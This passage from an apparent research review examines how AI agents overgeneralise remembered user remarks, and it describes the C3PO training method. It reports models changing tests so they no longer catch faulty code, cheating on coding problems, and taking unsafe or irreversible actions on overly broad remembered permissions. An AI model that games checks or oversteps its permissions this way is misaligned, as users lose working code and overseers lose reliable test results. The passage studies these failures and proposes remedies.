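| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The rise from the first column to the second is entirely read-time overgeneralisation. Notes did more harm than transcripts for four of the five models, and many of the notes were too broad. After one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A language model rated 599 notes on a five-level scale of breadth and judged 93% of them to be broader than the user's instruction. The researchers may have encouraged this by asking the agents for notes that would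 help the user "in future sessions".

Notes with narrower wording, in the lower part of the scale, still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. This is weaker evidence of read-time error than the transcripts, because the lower part of the scale includes notes one level broader than the typical instruction. The GPT-5.6 results also suggest read-time error. Only 15% of its notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes also increased unsafe actions.

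In another experiment, giving agents their own notes from earlier jobs increased errors for all five Claude models, but giving them transcripts increased errors only for Sonnet 4.6. The agents first did ten jobs in which the code was correct but its test was out of date, so the right fix was to change the test. They then worked on faulty code whose test correctly detected the fault. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 0.8% of runs with transcripts of the same ten jobs and 3.2% with no memory. The notes included the procedure but not the reason for it. Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 78.0% of runs with notes, 44.7% with transcripts and 11.0% with no memory, so it also made many errors when reading transcripts.

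Fable 5 was the least affected in the everyday scenarios, but newer models are not always safer. On a separate set of coding problems that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised the cheating rate by 45 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and by only 4 for the older Sonnet 4.6.

These tests all involved text and code, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks outside the scope of the remembered remarks, so the percentages don't show how often an assistant would make such mistakes in ordinary use. The problem should also affect robots that keep written notes, because the error occurs before the robot moves. It matters most for permissions. A household that tires of questions about parcels might say "just move them", and the robot might then throw out a photograph without asking. A prohibition applied too broadly would usually cause only a needless refusal.

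Liang and colleagues suggest storing the task, the occasion and the speaker with each permission, and having the agent ask the user before it does anything irreversible based on a remembered preference. The Yale records include neither the speaker nor the occasion. Liang and colleagues have not tested these remedies. They also advise checking an agent's actions as well as its notes.

### Training on one remark

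A robot could avoid notes if its model learned directly from the remark. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tried to do this without changing unrelated behaviour. In their example, a user tells a writing assistant not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. The assistant should drop them there but keep using them in messages to friends.

Their method, C3PO, turns the remark into training data:

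1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the remark applies, such as an email to the boss asking for a day off.
2. It also writes near misses, which look similar but should not change, such as an email to a colleague.
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
4. The model being trained answers everything as it normally would. For the requests in step 1, it also writes a revised answer that follows the remark.
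5. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the originals in step 1, and makes the model keep its original answers everywhere else.

Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

L = L_prefer(applies) + λ₁ L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ L_copy(near misses)

L_prefer falls as the model favours the revised answers more, and L_copy falls as the model reproduces its old answers more closely. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly the method preserves existing behaviour.

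The researchers tested 100 remarks on Mistral 7B, a small text-only model. They scored how much better its answers followed each remark where it applied, and how much they changed where they should have stayed the same.

| Method | Improvement where the remark applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| put the remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| the same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
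| train only on cases where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the model had the user's exact words and an instruction to apply them selectively, but it still applied them too widely. Liang and colleagues call this read-time overgeneralisation. When the model reasoned before answering, it became more cautious everywhere, including where it should have changed. With C3PO, the model lost some of the improvement but avoided most of the unwanted change.

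C3PO would be harder to use on a household correction, because a remark about emails to a boss specifies where it applies and "Don't, that's Casey's!" does not. GPT-4 would have to classify picking up Blake's mug as a case to change or a near miss, and training would then build that guess into the model. C3PO can preserve a scope that somebody has already settled, but it can't determine whether the household minds about Blake's things. A home would also produce dozens of remarks, whereas the researchers combined only two at a time, with almost no loss.

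Later work has developed other ways to train on comments. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges them by how much of a comment they keep, from the full text to a single score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps the text, and its model learns which answers tend to get which comments, then produces the kind of answer that gets praise. But each comment is about one answer to one request, so the method does not address where else the comment should apply.

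Several recent tests address scope in text-based assistants that remember their users. According to *OP-Bench* (2026), ordinary memory tests can give high scores to an assistant that brings up personal details too often. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the remembered preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so the answer should change only if the preference no longer applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested how well four memory systems learn how people like an assistant to work with them. Systems that searched a store of past conversations did no better than an assistant with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped the assistant choose the right preference and notice when it changed, but the assistant still used preferences in situations where they didn't belong.
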